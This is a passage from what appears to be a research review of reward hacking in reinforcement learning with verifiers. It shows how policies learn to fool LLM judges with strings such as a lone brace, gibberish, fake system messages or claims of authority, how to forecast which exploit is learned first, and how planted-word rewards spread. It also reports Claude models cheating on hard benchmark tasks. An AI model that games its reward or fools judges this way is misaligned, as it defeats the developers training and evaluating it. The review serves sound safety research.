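| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (fine-tuned) | 0.73 / 0.62 | 18.8% | 29.5% | 10.6% | Exploited from about iteration 450 |
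| general-verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.1% | No exploitation reported |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | No exploitation |

Forecasts based on accuracy would have been wrong for the first two verifiers. The average over the 13 kinds is a better predictor, since the exploited verifier has the highest average, but the researchers built this test after seeing the exploitation. An auditor who saw only the base verifier's results would still probably have rejected that verifier, because it accepted more than a fifth of the answers in four of the 13 kinds, including both kinds that the policy used against the fine-tuned verifier.

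Acceptance rates for a single kind of bad answer are also misleading. Both the base verifier and general-verifier accepted gibberish more often than the fine-tuned verifier did, the base verifier about twice as often. But the policy learned to write gibberish only when trained against the fine-tuned verifier.

### Why the policy exploited one verifier and not the other

Huang and colleagues note that fine-tuning made the verifier easier to fool. Its acceptance rate rose for 11 of the 13 kinds, from 1.7% to 32.5% for fake system messages and from 21.7% to 35.0% for claims of authority. This may explain why the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier, but not why the original verifier went unexploited when it already accepted so many worthless answers. They also suggest that verifiers are vulnerable because they write out their reasoning, which an answer can disrupt. The xVerify run supports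 this, but both verifiers in the pair write out their reasoning, so that can't explain why only one was exploited.

The researchers suggest that the policy was not strong enough to find the base verifier's weaknesses. This is hard to accept, because the same starting model found two exploits in the other run, a lone brace and random characters, that take no skill to write. More plausibly, the policy seldom produced the specific strings that the base verifier accepts. The researchers did not report how often the policy wrote such strings before exploitation began, so the experiments don't test this explanation.

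Another possibility is that the two verifiers differ much more on particular strings than on whole categories of strings. The 23.6% and 29.5% rates for stray symbols are averages over several symbols. When Lyu and colleagues tested the opening brace alone, the fine-tuned verifier accepted it on 63% of problems and the base verifier on only 13%.

A difference that large could determine whether exploiting the verifier raises the policy's reward. In the xVerify run, where the training reward was accurate, the policy's ordinary answers received an average reward of 0.43 at step 50 and 0.56 at step 550. A policy that answered every problem with a brace would receive more than that from the fine-tuned verifier (about 0.63) and much less from the base verifier (about 0.13). But on problems the policy almost never solves, even a small chance of acceptance raises the expected reward, so this comparison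 alone doesn't show that the base verifier is safe.

The gibberish test used random characters, whereas training favors whatever gibberish the verifier accepts. The policy may therefore have found strings that the fine-tuned verifier accepted far more often than the 10.6% rate in the test.

The two verifiers also had different prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Only the fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the original question, and only the base verifier's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The base verifier still accepted gibberish, but the instruction may have made it less likely to accept other strings, such as the brace.

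Run length could also matter. Exploitation of the fine-tuned verifier began between about step 200 and step 450, depending on the dataset. If the policy earns reward from worthless answers less often under the base verifier, the run might have ended before exploitation could begin.

Finally, the difference could be due to chance. Training samples responses at random, so two runs with identical settings can produce different strings. Across the three datasets, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs but did not exploit the base verifier in its only run. If the two verifiers were equally exploitable and exploitation happened in only three of the four runs, the probability that the base verifier's run would be the exception is one in four.

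One pair of verifiers can't separate these explanations, because the verifiers differ in weights, prompts and acceptance rates for individual strings, and the policies also differ after the first update. Under each explanation, one verifier would be exploited and the other would not. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train the same starting policy against different verifiers, vary how often the policy produces a given string while keeping the verifier fixed, and repeat each run with new random seeds. In a later rerun with a smaller policy and hard problems, Lyu and colleagues found that the policy exploited the base verifier in one of three runs and the fine-tuned verifier in all three.

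## Fourteen known flaws, seven judges: predicting which is exploited first

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a small policy to produce 14 known kinds of worthless answer at different rates, trained it against seven judges that differed in how often they accepted each kind, and recorded which kind it exploited first. The judges' false-positive rates were informative on their own, but the kind with the highest rate was exploited first in only half of the runs where any exploitation occurred. The kind with the highest exposure was exploited first in all of those runs.

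### Calculating exposure

Exposure is the average number of rewarded instances of a pattern that a training step would contain if the policy still behaved as it did at the start:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate × responses per step.

In one run, the judge was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small math model. It accepted a sham explanation, which mentions theorems but contains no mathematics, on 90% of problems. It accepted a claim of authority, which credits the answer to "advanced algorithms", on 61%. An auditor who tested only the judge would therefore rank the sham explanation as the greater risk.

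But the starting policy gave the sham explanation in only 0.59% of its responses and the claim of authority in 2.13%. With 256 responses per step, exposure was 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90, or about 1.4, for the sham explanation and 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3, for the claim of authority. The policy exploited the claim of authority, with onset at step 60.

A developer can measure both factors before training. Lyu and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on 471 problems and the propensity on 4,000 responses from the starting policy. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its propensity is probably below 0.075% and its exposure below 0.19.

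Measuring propensity as the total probability that the policy assigns to a pattern's string gave forecasts about as good as those from the sampled frequency. Using the average probability per token, which favors short, repetitive strings, gave forecasts close to guesswork.

### Seeding the patterns

The 14 patterns are the 13 kinds of worthless answer from Huang and colleagues' test and the bare reasoning openers, which *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* counts among its "master keys". Lyu and colleagues chose one string for nearly every pattern and tested it on each judge with the same prompt and settings they would use in training. (Gibberish needed a fresh random string for each problem.)

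An unaltered policy almost never produces these worthless strings, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce them more often. They replaced some of the solutions in 2,000 worked examples with the strings, so that each pattern made up 6, 24 or 80 of the examples (0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%).

They assigned these doses in a Latin square. They split the patterns at random into three groups and built three versions of the policy, giving each group a different dose in each version. Every pattern was therefore rare in one version, more common in another and most common in the third. This separates the effect of a pattern's frequency from anything else about the pattern that might make it easy to learn.

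The 36 main runs included 24 core runs, which paired each of four judges with each version of the policy on both a hard and an easy pool of problems. The core judges were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, xVerify-0.5B-I and the base and fine-tuned verifiers from Huang and colleagues. Nine more runs used three held-out judges (general-verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) on the hard pool. The other three runs were controls without seeded patterns.

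Each run lasted 300 steps. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 problems twice, which gave 200 answers. The study's onset rule requires a five-point rise, which means at least ten extra answers showing one pattern in each of two successive evaluations. The study can't date onset more precisely than ten steps.

### Which pattern came first

Twelve of the 33 seeded runs had at least one exploitation event, and none of the controls did. The table compares the measurements that could have served as forecasts.

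| Measurement before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploit top | Mean reciprocal rank of the first exploit | AUROC on the core runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.71 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.52 | 0.847 |
| Static accuracy of the judge | Cannot rank patterns | – | 0.379 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. The policy exploited nine of the 336 combinations of run and pattern in the core runs.

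The false-positive rate was already a good predictor by this measure, partly because the judges seldom accept most of the patterns, so even a simple audit can rule out most of the 336 combinations. Ordering the few dangerous patterns is harder, and the audit of the judge got the order right only half the time. The false-positive rate may be enough for a developer who wants a list of strings to block.

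Static accuracy did worse than guessing. Each judge has a single accuracy score, which can't distinguish between patterns in the same run, and the core runs include only four judges. Accuracy was therefore useless for this task, but the result is weak evidence that accurate judges are more exploitable in general.

The 12 successes are not independent, because the runs began from only three versions of the policy and runs from the same version share their propensities. Six later runs, each with its own starting policy, bring the number of versions to nine. For all nine, exposure correctly predicted which pattern came first in every run with an event. The false-positive rate did so for only two versions, and propensity for four. Counted by version, exposure's advantage over the false-positive rate is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but its advantage over propensity falls just short of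 significance (p = 0.063).

On the held-out judges, exposure again ranked the first exploit highest in all five runs with an event, while the false-positive rate did so in three. The AUROC values were 0.995 for exposure and 0.979 for the false-positive rate, too close to settle which is better. In the core runs, no pattern had been exploited first at an exposure below 1.92, so the researchers predicted an event in a held-out run only if some pattern reached that level. This was correct in eight of the nine runs. The exception was a run with general-verifier, where the highest exposure was 2.74 but no event occurred.

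The researchers chose held-out judges that accepted at least one string about 10% of the time. The more recent Qwen3.8-27B did not qualify because it accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and the other strings on none. Even at the highest measured propensity for those two patterns, their exposure would have stayed below 0.17. There may therefore be little to forecast for some current judges, at least among the known patterns.

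### How much the dose mattered

None of the 112 core combinations seeded at 0.3% led to an event, compared with two of 112 at 1.2% and seven of 112 at 4.0%. The trend fell just short of significance (p = 0.056), mainly because all nine events involved only four of the patterns. With so few patterns, no result in this design could have had a p-value below 0.017.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of dose in a different task. The models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code but could also earn reward by changing the problem or the test. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, and then trained the models with GRPO. Cheating took hold most slowly in all three models when the share was 5%, and in two of them the final rate of cheating was also lower at that share.

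The same study shows that the share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data doesn't alone determine whether a model learns to exploit the test. After fine-tuning on a larger dataset in which about 1.2% of examples showed cheating, several models learned the exploit within 100 steps, but Llama-3.1-8B never did. This doesn't contradict the exposure account, because two models can learn the same examples to different degrees. Sampling from the model itself is therefore a safer way to estimate its propensity to cheat.

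### Huang and colleagues' two verifiers again

The core runs included the base verifier that had not been exploited in its original run and the fine-tuned verifier that had. Lyu and colleagues measured their accuracy on the policy's own answers, half of which were correct. The base verifier scored 0.933 and the fine-tuned one 0.979. The more accurate verifier was again the more exploitable, with exploitation events in all three of its hard-pool runs and in only one of the base verifier's.

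The runs against the two verifiers started from the same three policies, so a difference in starting propensities can't explain the result. The verifiers' different acceptance rates for particular strings can explain it. If a policy writes a lone brace in 4% of its responses, the brace has an exposure of about 6.5 under the fine-tuned verifier, which accepts it 63% of the time, and about 1.3 under the base verifier, which accepts it 13% of the time. The first value is well above the lowest exposure at which a main run had an event, and the second is below it.

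The one event under the base verifier shows that a policy could have exploited that verifier all along by producing the right strings often enough. This indirectly supports the explanation that the original policy seldom produced them. The support is only indirect because the original runs used a larger policy, whose propensities nobody measured, and scored 8,192 responses per step, compared with the rerun's 256. The verifiers also kept their different prompts, so the rerun can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the prompt.

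### Why exploitation required hard problems

All exploitation events occurred on the hard pool. Twelve pairs of core runs differed only in the pool, and in seven of them the policy exploited a pattern on hard problems but none on easy ones. On the easy pool, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread, although that is almost five times the level at which exploitation occurred on hard problems.

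The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems. They accepted 14.7% of the worthless answers in each pool. What differed was the number of other responses that earned reward. Under GRPO, an accepted response in a group of eight with acceptance rate q has the advantage

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

(The 7 appears because the standard deviation has seven in its denominator instead of eight.) Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems (q = 0.2), which gives an advantage of √3.5, or about 1.87. They accepted about 65% of responses to easy problems (q = 0.65), which gives an advantage of about 0.69. Each accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.7 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

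Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for only part of this gap. Some versions of GRPO skip that step, and the advantage is then 1 − q, which is still 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones.

Rejections matter too, because a worthless answer that the judge rejects has a negative advantage. Averaging over acceptances and rejections gives an expected advantage proportional to

(FPR − q₀)/√(q₀(1 − q₀)),

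where FPR is the pattern's false-positive rate and q₀ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. This is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's ordinary output. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same principle from a simplified model of GRPO. They compare it to natural selection, in which a type spreads only if its fitness is above the population's average.

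The claim of authority in the earlier example (FPR 0.61) has an expected advantage of about 1.0 on hard problems (q₀ = 0.2) and about −0.08 on easy ones (q₀ = 0.65). Training on easy problems would therefore slowly discourage this pattern, even though the judge accepts it more than half the time. The sham explanation (FPR 0.90) would still have an expected advantage of about 0.5 on easy problems, compared with about 1.75 on hard ones.

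Lyu and colleagues multiply this quantity by propensity to get the expected-advantage score:

propensity × (FPR − q₀)/√(q₀(1 − q₀)).

Like exposure, it ranked the first exploit top in all 12 runs, and it raised the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993. Nearly all the improvement came from giving lower scores to patterns on the easy pool. This was a secondary analysis, but neither measure has fitted parameters. Computing it takes little extra work, since a developer only has to run the judge on a few hundred ordinary responses.

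The two pools differed in the sources of their problems as well as in difficulty, which weakens the comparison. The researchers checked acceptance rates on problems from a single dataset and found a similar gap between the pools, but they didn't train on such a set.

Difficulty can also encourage exploitation without any training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives AI agents standard and hard versions of the same tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat in both. Two models from late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, never cheated on the standard versions but cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones. The benchmark does not update the models, so the advantage formula can't explain this directly. A model may try a shortcut more often when solving the task honestly takes longer. If so, hard problems would raise a pattern's propensity as well as its advantage.

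### When exploitation begins

Higher exposure also meant earlier onset. Across the first events of the 12 main runs, Lyu and colleagues fitted

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x,

where t is the onset step and x the exposure. This is close to t = 281/x. An exposure of 2 gives a predicted onset around step 138, and an exposure of 4 around step 67. It is as if the policy needed a roughly fixed number of rewards for a pattern before the pattern took off. The actual number before an event ranged from 234 to 804. Winning patterns collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate that exposure implied, because they were already spreading before the event.

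The model by Rad and colleagues suggests why onset should depend on exposure in this way. Suppose a pattern has a small probability p and an average advantage g over other responses. The policy assigns each type of response a raw score, or logit, which determines its probability. Training raises the pattern's logit at a rate proportional to p · g, since the pattern gets an update only when the policy samples it. A given rise in the logit then increases the probability by an amount that is also proportional to p. With a learning rate η, the two effects combine to give

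dp/dt = η · g · p².

The time to grow from a starting propensity p₀ to some much larger share is therefore about 1/(η · g · p₀), so halving p₀ doubles that time. Since g is the expected advantage, p₀ · g is the expected-advantage score, and the predicted onset time is inversely proportional to that score.

If growth were proportional to p instead of p², the wait would depend on the logarithm of 1/p₀, and halving the propensity would add only a fixed delay. Lyu and colleagues tested a formula of this kind. Its rank correlation with onset was 0.73, compared with −0.84 for exposure (negative because higher exposure means earlier onset). With only 14 events, the difference in strength is too small to rule out the logarithmic formula.

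The derivation also raises the question of whether exposure should include the number of responses per step. GRPO averages its updates over the responses in a step, so their number does not appear in the predicted waiting time. A larger batch makes a rare pattern more likely to appear at all, but it may not help a pattern that already appears regularly to spread in fewer steps. Every run in the study used 256 responses per step, so we can't tell from the data whether exposure should include this number, and the cutoff of 1.92 may not apply to other batch sizes.

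### Separating the two factors

In the main runs, the most exposed pattern often also had a high false-positive rate. To separate the factors, the researchers ran six further experiments on hard problems, each with only two seeded patterns. The seeded examples made up 3% or 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. In four runs, the lower-exposure pattern had the higher false-positive rate, so exposure and the judge's audit led to opposite predictions. In the other two, the lower-exposure pattern had the higher propensity.

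| Judge | Pattern with higher exposure | Pattern with lower exposure | Forecast that disagreed with exposure | Predicted onset (90% window) | Actual onset | Later exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Claim of authority, 3.33 | Sham explanation, 1.35 | False-positive rate | 82 (44–153) | 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Claim of authority, 3.37 | Sham explanation, 0.89 | False-positive rate | 81 (43–151) | 50 | Sham explanation, step 70 |
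| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Brace, 4.33 | "Thought process:", 1.46 | False-positive rate | 62 (33–117) | 40 | "Thought process:", step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Brace, 4.55 | "Thought process:", 1.24 | False-positive rate | 59 (32–111) | 40 | "Thought process:", step 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Sham explanation, 3.23 | Fake system message, 1.43 | Propensity | 84 (45–158) | 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Sham explanation, 3.66 | Fake system message, 1.55 | Propensity | 74 (40–139) | 50 | None |

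In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. This is the study's best evidence that both factors matter, since neither alone would have predicted all six results.

The timing forecasts were less impressive. Every onset fell inside its predicted window, but each window spans a factor of about 3.5, and every onset came 27% to 38% earlier than the central prediction. So the fit from the main runs predicted somewhat late onsets for this setup. The leading exposures ranged only from 3.23 to 4.55, so these runs barely test how onset changes with exposure.

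The experiments also cover only cases with a clear leader. The researchers trained a policy only if its leading pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the runner-up, and in practice the ratio was always above 2. They dropped another planned pair because small errors in measuring propensity could have reversed the forecast.

In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated core runs with one pattern masked, so that a rule rejected it regardless of the judge's verdict. They chose cases where exposure and the false-positive rate would then give different forecasts, and recorded the forecasts before training. In two of the runs, they masked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In a third, with the fine-tuned verifier, they masked the original first exploit, and the policy moved to the pattern with the next highest exposure.

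The fourth forecast failed. With the original first exploit masked under Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the fake system message had the highest exposure but did not spread. The judge accepted it 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses, so the expected advantage was only about 0.09 and the frequent rewards had little effect.

The expected-advantage score corrects this mistake but also mispredicted the run. Like the false-positive rate, it ranked the sham explanation first, but the policy exploited the claim of authority. The two patterns had nearly equal exposures, 2.15 and 2.04.

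Forecasts based on the false-positive rate were wrong in all four masked runs. This result overstates the measure's weakness, because the researchers had selected runs in which it and exposure led to different forecasts. The masked runs also reuse the judges, policies and random seeds of the main runs, and the researchers rightly leave them out of the pooled statistics.

Masking the original first exploit delayed the first event by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Blocking the most exposed string may therefore gain little time if the judge accepts other strings that the policy produces nearly as often.

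### Why another pattern can take over

In six runs, a second pattern became common after the first, and in all six it had a higher false-positive rate than the earlier one. So the audit of the judge was informative about which pattern would come next, even though it often failed to predict the first exploit.

The expected-advantage formula explains this. As the first exploit spreads, it raises the average reward against which each response is compared. Once nearly every response is a claim of authority, which the judge accepts 61% of the time, another such claim has an expected advantage close to zero. A sham explanation, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, then has an expected advantage of about 0.6. If the policy still occasionally samples sham explanations, training will reinforce them.

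The two-pattern runs fit this account. When the sham explanation came first, the other seeded pattern was the fake system message, which the judge accepted only 30% of the time. It could not beat the new average, and it never took over.

Chance also seems to affect whether a takeover happens. In the two runs with the claim of authority, the sham explanation took over only in the run where its starting propensity was lower (0.39% versus 0.59%). The first exploit can crowd out a better-rewarded pattern before the policy samples that pattern enough. In Rad and colleagues' simplified model, one type of response also eventually dominates, and among equally rewarded types it is the one with the highest initial probability.

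Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze how exploits compete with correct answers. Let h be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For each group of responses (accepted but wrong, correct, and rejected), they take the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, which is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make that group more likely. Let u be the gradient for wrong accepted responses minus the gradient for correct ones, and v the gradient for correct responses minus the gradient for rejected ones. The share h grows exactly when

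u · v + h‖u‖² > 0.

The term u · v is positive if learning to give correct answers also helps exploits spread, and negative if it works against them. The other term is never negative and increases with h. If u · v is negative, exploits decline while they are rare but spread once h exceeds −u · v/‖u‖². The analysis assumes that the judge accepts every correct answer. Because u and v change as the policy learns, it gives the direction of change at one moment, not over a whole run. It does show how exploitation can reinforce itself after onset.

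Exposure predicts the first exploit well. In a longer run, false-positive rates should matter more, as long as the policy keeps producing the patterns that the judge accepts most often. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from six takeovers in runs of at most 300 steps.

### How far the results reach

The evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Larger policies may find strings that belong to none of the 14 patterns. Exposure can't rank a flaw nobody has listed, because measuring either of its factors requires knowing what to look for.

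Seeding also makes forecasting easier than usual. Fine-tuning taught the policy the exact strings that the researchers had tested on the judge, so the measured false-positive rate applied directly to the policy's output. Without seeding, a policy might write a different symbol or a reworded claim, which the judge could accept at a very different rate. In the main runs, worthless strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. The two-pattern runs use more realistic amounts of seeding, but they still use exact strings.

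Exposure can also be high without exploitation growing. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied natural errors in the tests that come with MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the starting policy and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. This count combines propensity and false-positive rate. It predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow over 400 steps of GRPO in any of three models, and in one it fell.

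In this setting, a policy gains little by learning to write wrong programs. The wrong programs that were accepted were ordinary failed attempts, and all 55 in the largest group Zhang examined were different. A lone brace works across problems with a weak verifier, but no single string did here, so rewarding one wrong program may have done little to make the policy write others. Exposure probably predicts exploitation better when the same behavior earns reward on many prompts.

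The study differs most from ordinary training in the natural rates of these patterns. The unaltered policy gave only five worthless answers in 76,800 responses. Even if all five had been the same pattern and the judge had accepted them all, that pattern's exposure would have been about 0.017. Extending the timing fit to that exposure gives an onset around step 19,000. The fit has no data near that range, so the figure is only a rough indication of why no exploitation began in 300 steps.

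## Planted words: how rare a rewarded behavior can be and still be learned

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that no level of rarity makes a flaw safe, though the math-judge runs could suggest that a sufficiently rare flaw is harmless within an ordinary training budget. Prime Intellect sells training infrastructure, and its post announces free credits for people who run similar experiments on its platform. The post reports no repeated seeds, so each number below probably comes from a single run.

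Nearly all the experiments trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, for 100 steps and secretly rewarded it for using one arbitrary word. Most prompts asked for a short text that followed mechanical rules, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. A program computed a visible score V for following the rules and a hidden score H, which was 1 if the response contained the planted word and 0 otherwise. The reward was

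(1 − w) · V + w · H,

where w is the weight of the hidden score. The prompt never mentioned the planted word.

### Six words in a forest story

To study how rarity affects learning, Prime Intellect dropped the rules, asked for a story about an ancient forest, and did a separate run for each of six words. The last column below shows the results of applying the timing fit from the math-judge runs to the same exposures.

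| Word | Starting rate | Rewarded responses per step at that rate | Step at which half the responses had the word | Onset predicted by the math-judge fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 26 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2.0 | 18 | 138 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 476 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 723 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | Not reached (47.7% at step 100) | 1,477 |

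The third column assumes that the batch size of 128 counts responses. The post doesn't specify this, but the numbers are consistent with it. Every starting rate is a multiple of 1/640, or one response in five batches, and 47.7% is 61 out of 128.

Prime Intellect describes the relationship above about 1% as log-linear, with each doubling of the starting rate saving three to five steps. Only three words are in that range, and "whisper" was past the 50% mark before training began, so only two points support that description. Prime Intellect also says the relationship flattens below 1%, but the table mostly suggests that it gets steeper. From "midnight" down to "ocean", each halving of the rate adds about 15 steps, and from "copper" to "Tuesday" a single halving adds more than 55. "Ocean" and "copper" took almost equally long, but their rates correspond to three and two responses out of 640,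 too few to tell them apart. If "Tuesday" appeared once in 640 responses, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

The words also differ in how well they suit the story. As the model learned to use "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model was changing the kind of story it wrote so that a weekday would fit. Learning "copper" caused almost no such changes. Some of the delay in learning "Tuesday" may therefore come from its poor fit rather than its rarity. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by rotating the doses among their patterns.

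### Why the threshold moves

In the main math-judge runs, no pattern with an exposure below about 1.9 rewarded responses per step was exploited. "Ocean", "copper" and "Tuesday" all started well below that level, but the model learned all three. Each word reached half of all responses, the point recorded in the table, much sooner than the fit predicts for a rise of only five points.

The learning rate is an obvious possible cause of the speedup. Prime Intellect used 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate in the math-judge runs. In the simplified model of GRPO described earlier, the waiting time is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a hundredfold increase would cut the wait from 1,477 steps to about 15. The actual speedup was smaller, and the two setups differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

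*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides better controlled evidence from 325 training runs on programming problems with exploitable tests. The researchers define onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses cheat. Changing the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt or the order of the prompts moved the onset even when the starting policy was the same, and a policy that cheated more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵, random halves of the ten repeated runs always had the same median onset. Training probably ended before cheating became dominant, since the researchers record the final step as the onset when that happens.

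They also found that sampling more responses per prompt can make onset earlier. A short calculation for GRPO suggests why. If exactly one response in a group of G earns a reward and the others all score the same, the rewarded response's advantage is roughly √G. The average push toward a rare pattern with propensity p is then about p · √G, so quadrupling the group size doubles it. The number of rewarded responses per step doesn't capture this effect, because 256 responses could be split into 32 groups of 8 or 4 groups of 64.

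The form of the reward also matters. A planted word adds to the reward, and the model can insert it without giving up the rest of the story. The math judges gave all-or-nothing rewards, and a lone brace replaces the solution, so the model loses whatever the solution would have earned. The forest story also had no rules to follow, so the planted word probably competed with few other sources of reward.

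Any exposure threshold also depends on the length of the run. In the math-judge fit, an exposure of about 0.9 gives onset at step 300, when those runs ended. In a run of 3,000 steps, the threshold would be about 0.1. A developer therefore can't apply a threshold from one setup to another with a different learning rate, reward or budget.

### Where "no safe rarity" goes too far

A rewarded behavior can also start above the math-judge threshold and still not be learned. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any response containing a chosen phrase, even if the answer was wrong. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of the starting responses, or about 15 of the 256 sampled per step. That is nearly eight times the threshold, yet the phrase faded and the model learned to solve the problems, reaching a true reward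 of 0.89. When the rewarded phrase was "reason step by", which started at 12.8%, the model ended up repeating the prompt and its true reward fell to 0.02.

Both phrases were somewhat more common in wrong answers than in right ones. The researchers conclude that a rare phrase of this kind fades because learning to answer correctly works against it, while a common one can take over. This is plausible because about a fifth of the starting responses were correct, so roughly 50 correct answers per step earned the same reward as the 15 or so containing "let me verify".

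A model can't learn a behavior from reward if it never produces that behavior during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, so a verifier that rewarded "python" did it no harm. With the same verifier, Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell to 0.6% correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, likewise concludes that a model can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can produce the output that triggers it.

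Prime Intellect accepts this condition, since it lists a nonzero starting probability among the requirements for reward hacking. It claims that any nonzero probability puts a behavior on the path to amplification. But its rarest word, which started at a rate of 0.16%, would appear about 20 times in the run's 12,800 responses even if that rate never rose. A word used once in a million responses would have about a 1% chance of appearing at all. The experiments are a useful warning that 0.16% was not rare enough to be safe in this setup, but they can't show what happens at rates a hundred or a thousand times lower.

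Regular reward isn't always enough for a behavior to be learned, either. In Zhang's study of leaky programming tests, wrong programs did not spread, even though in 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was wrong. In those groups, all the positive advantage went to wrong code.

### When the visible task has nothing left to teach

In its other main experiment, Prime Intellect used "silver" as the planted word throughout, restored the writing rules and changed only how the visible score was calculated.

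| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Step at which half the responses had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

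"Silver" took over sooner when the visible score could not improve, either because it was already perfect or because it was out of reach. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between gradients, in which a visible score that can still improve takes up most of the little information each response carries about how to change the model.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, give a formula that makes this more precise. For a reward consisting of an outcome O plus β times some feature Φ, the variance within a group of responses is

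Var(O) + β² · Var(Φ) + 2β · Cov(O, Φ).

If every response in the group has the same outcome, only the middle term remains, and β cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A single response with "silver" in a group of eight then has an advantage of about 2.5, however small w is. If w is 0.1 and the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, unrelated to the word, its average advantage is only about 0.5. (In versions of GRPO without the division, the word's average advantage doesn't depend on how much the visible scores vary, although noisier updates could still slow the learning.)

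The evidence for the pattern is weaker than the explanation for it. If the five settings had finished in random order, the three with a flat visible score would still have come first one time in ten. Repeated runs can also differ widely. When Deng and colleagues split ten runs of each setting into halves, the median onsets of the two halves differed by about 24% on average. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment with a binary judge in which training collapsed in 5 of 10 seeds. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is probably real, but the gap between 51 and 58 could easily be due to chance.

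Two attempts to discourage "silver" backfired. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks, and reports that this encouraged the exploit. It attributes this to the rule making a high visible score harder to reach. In another run, a system message told the model not to write about metals or metallic colors. "Silver" took off at step 41 with the message and step 64 without it. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it took off at step 53 with the message and step 66 without it. The message may have made "silver" more common from the start, and sampling the untrained model with and without the message would test this.

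### Easy tasks: safe with the math judges, risky with planted words

The results for easy tasks seem to contradict those of Lyu and colleagues, who saw no exploitation on easy problems. The two cases differ in whether the exploit can still raise the reward once the policy does the task well. A correct answer to an easy math problem already receives the full reward, so a worthless answer can't score higher and often scores lower. A perfect text without "silver" receives only 1 − w, so adding the word still raises its reward, and when every text is perfect, only this bonus distinguishes their rewards.

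On very hard tasks the two sets of results agree. Honest attempts rarely get any reward, so both a lone brace and a planted word stand out in their groups. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that cheating became dominant earlier when they ordered programming problems from easy to hard than under many other orders. They suggest that this order puts the hard problems together late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the cheating.

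Before choosing easier prompts as a safeguard, a developer would therefore need to know whether the judge's bias adds to the reward for good work or replaces it. A rubric judge that favors certain phrases gives a bonus even to excellent answers that use them. Easier prompts should help against a verifier that accepts empty answers, but they could help a model learn to exploit a favored phrase faster. Tasks of intermediate difficulty only delayed the spread of the planted word, which still reached half of the responses within 100 steps in all five settings.

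### A check for features that never vary

The variance formula also shows that some biases can't affect training, at least for a while, because the feature they reward never varies within a group.

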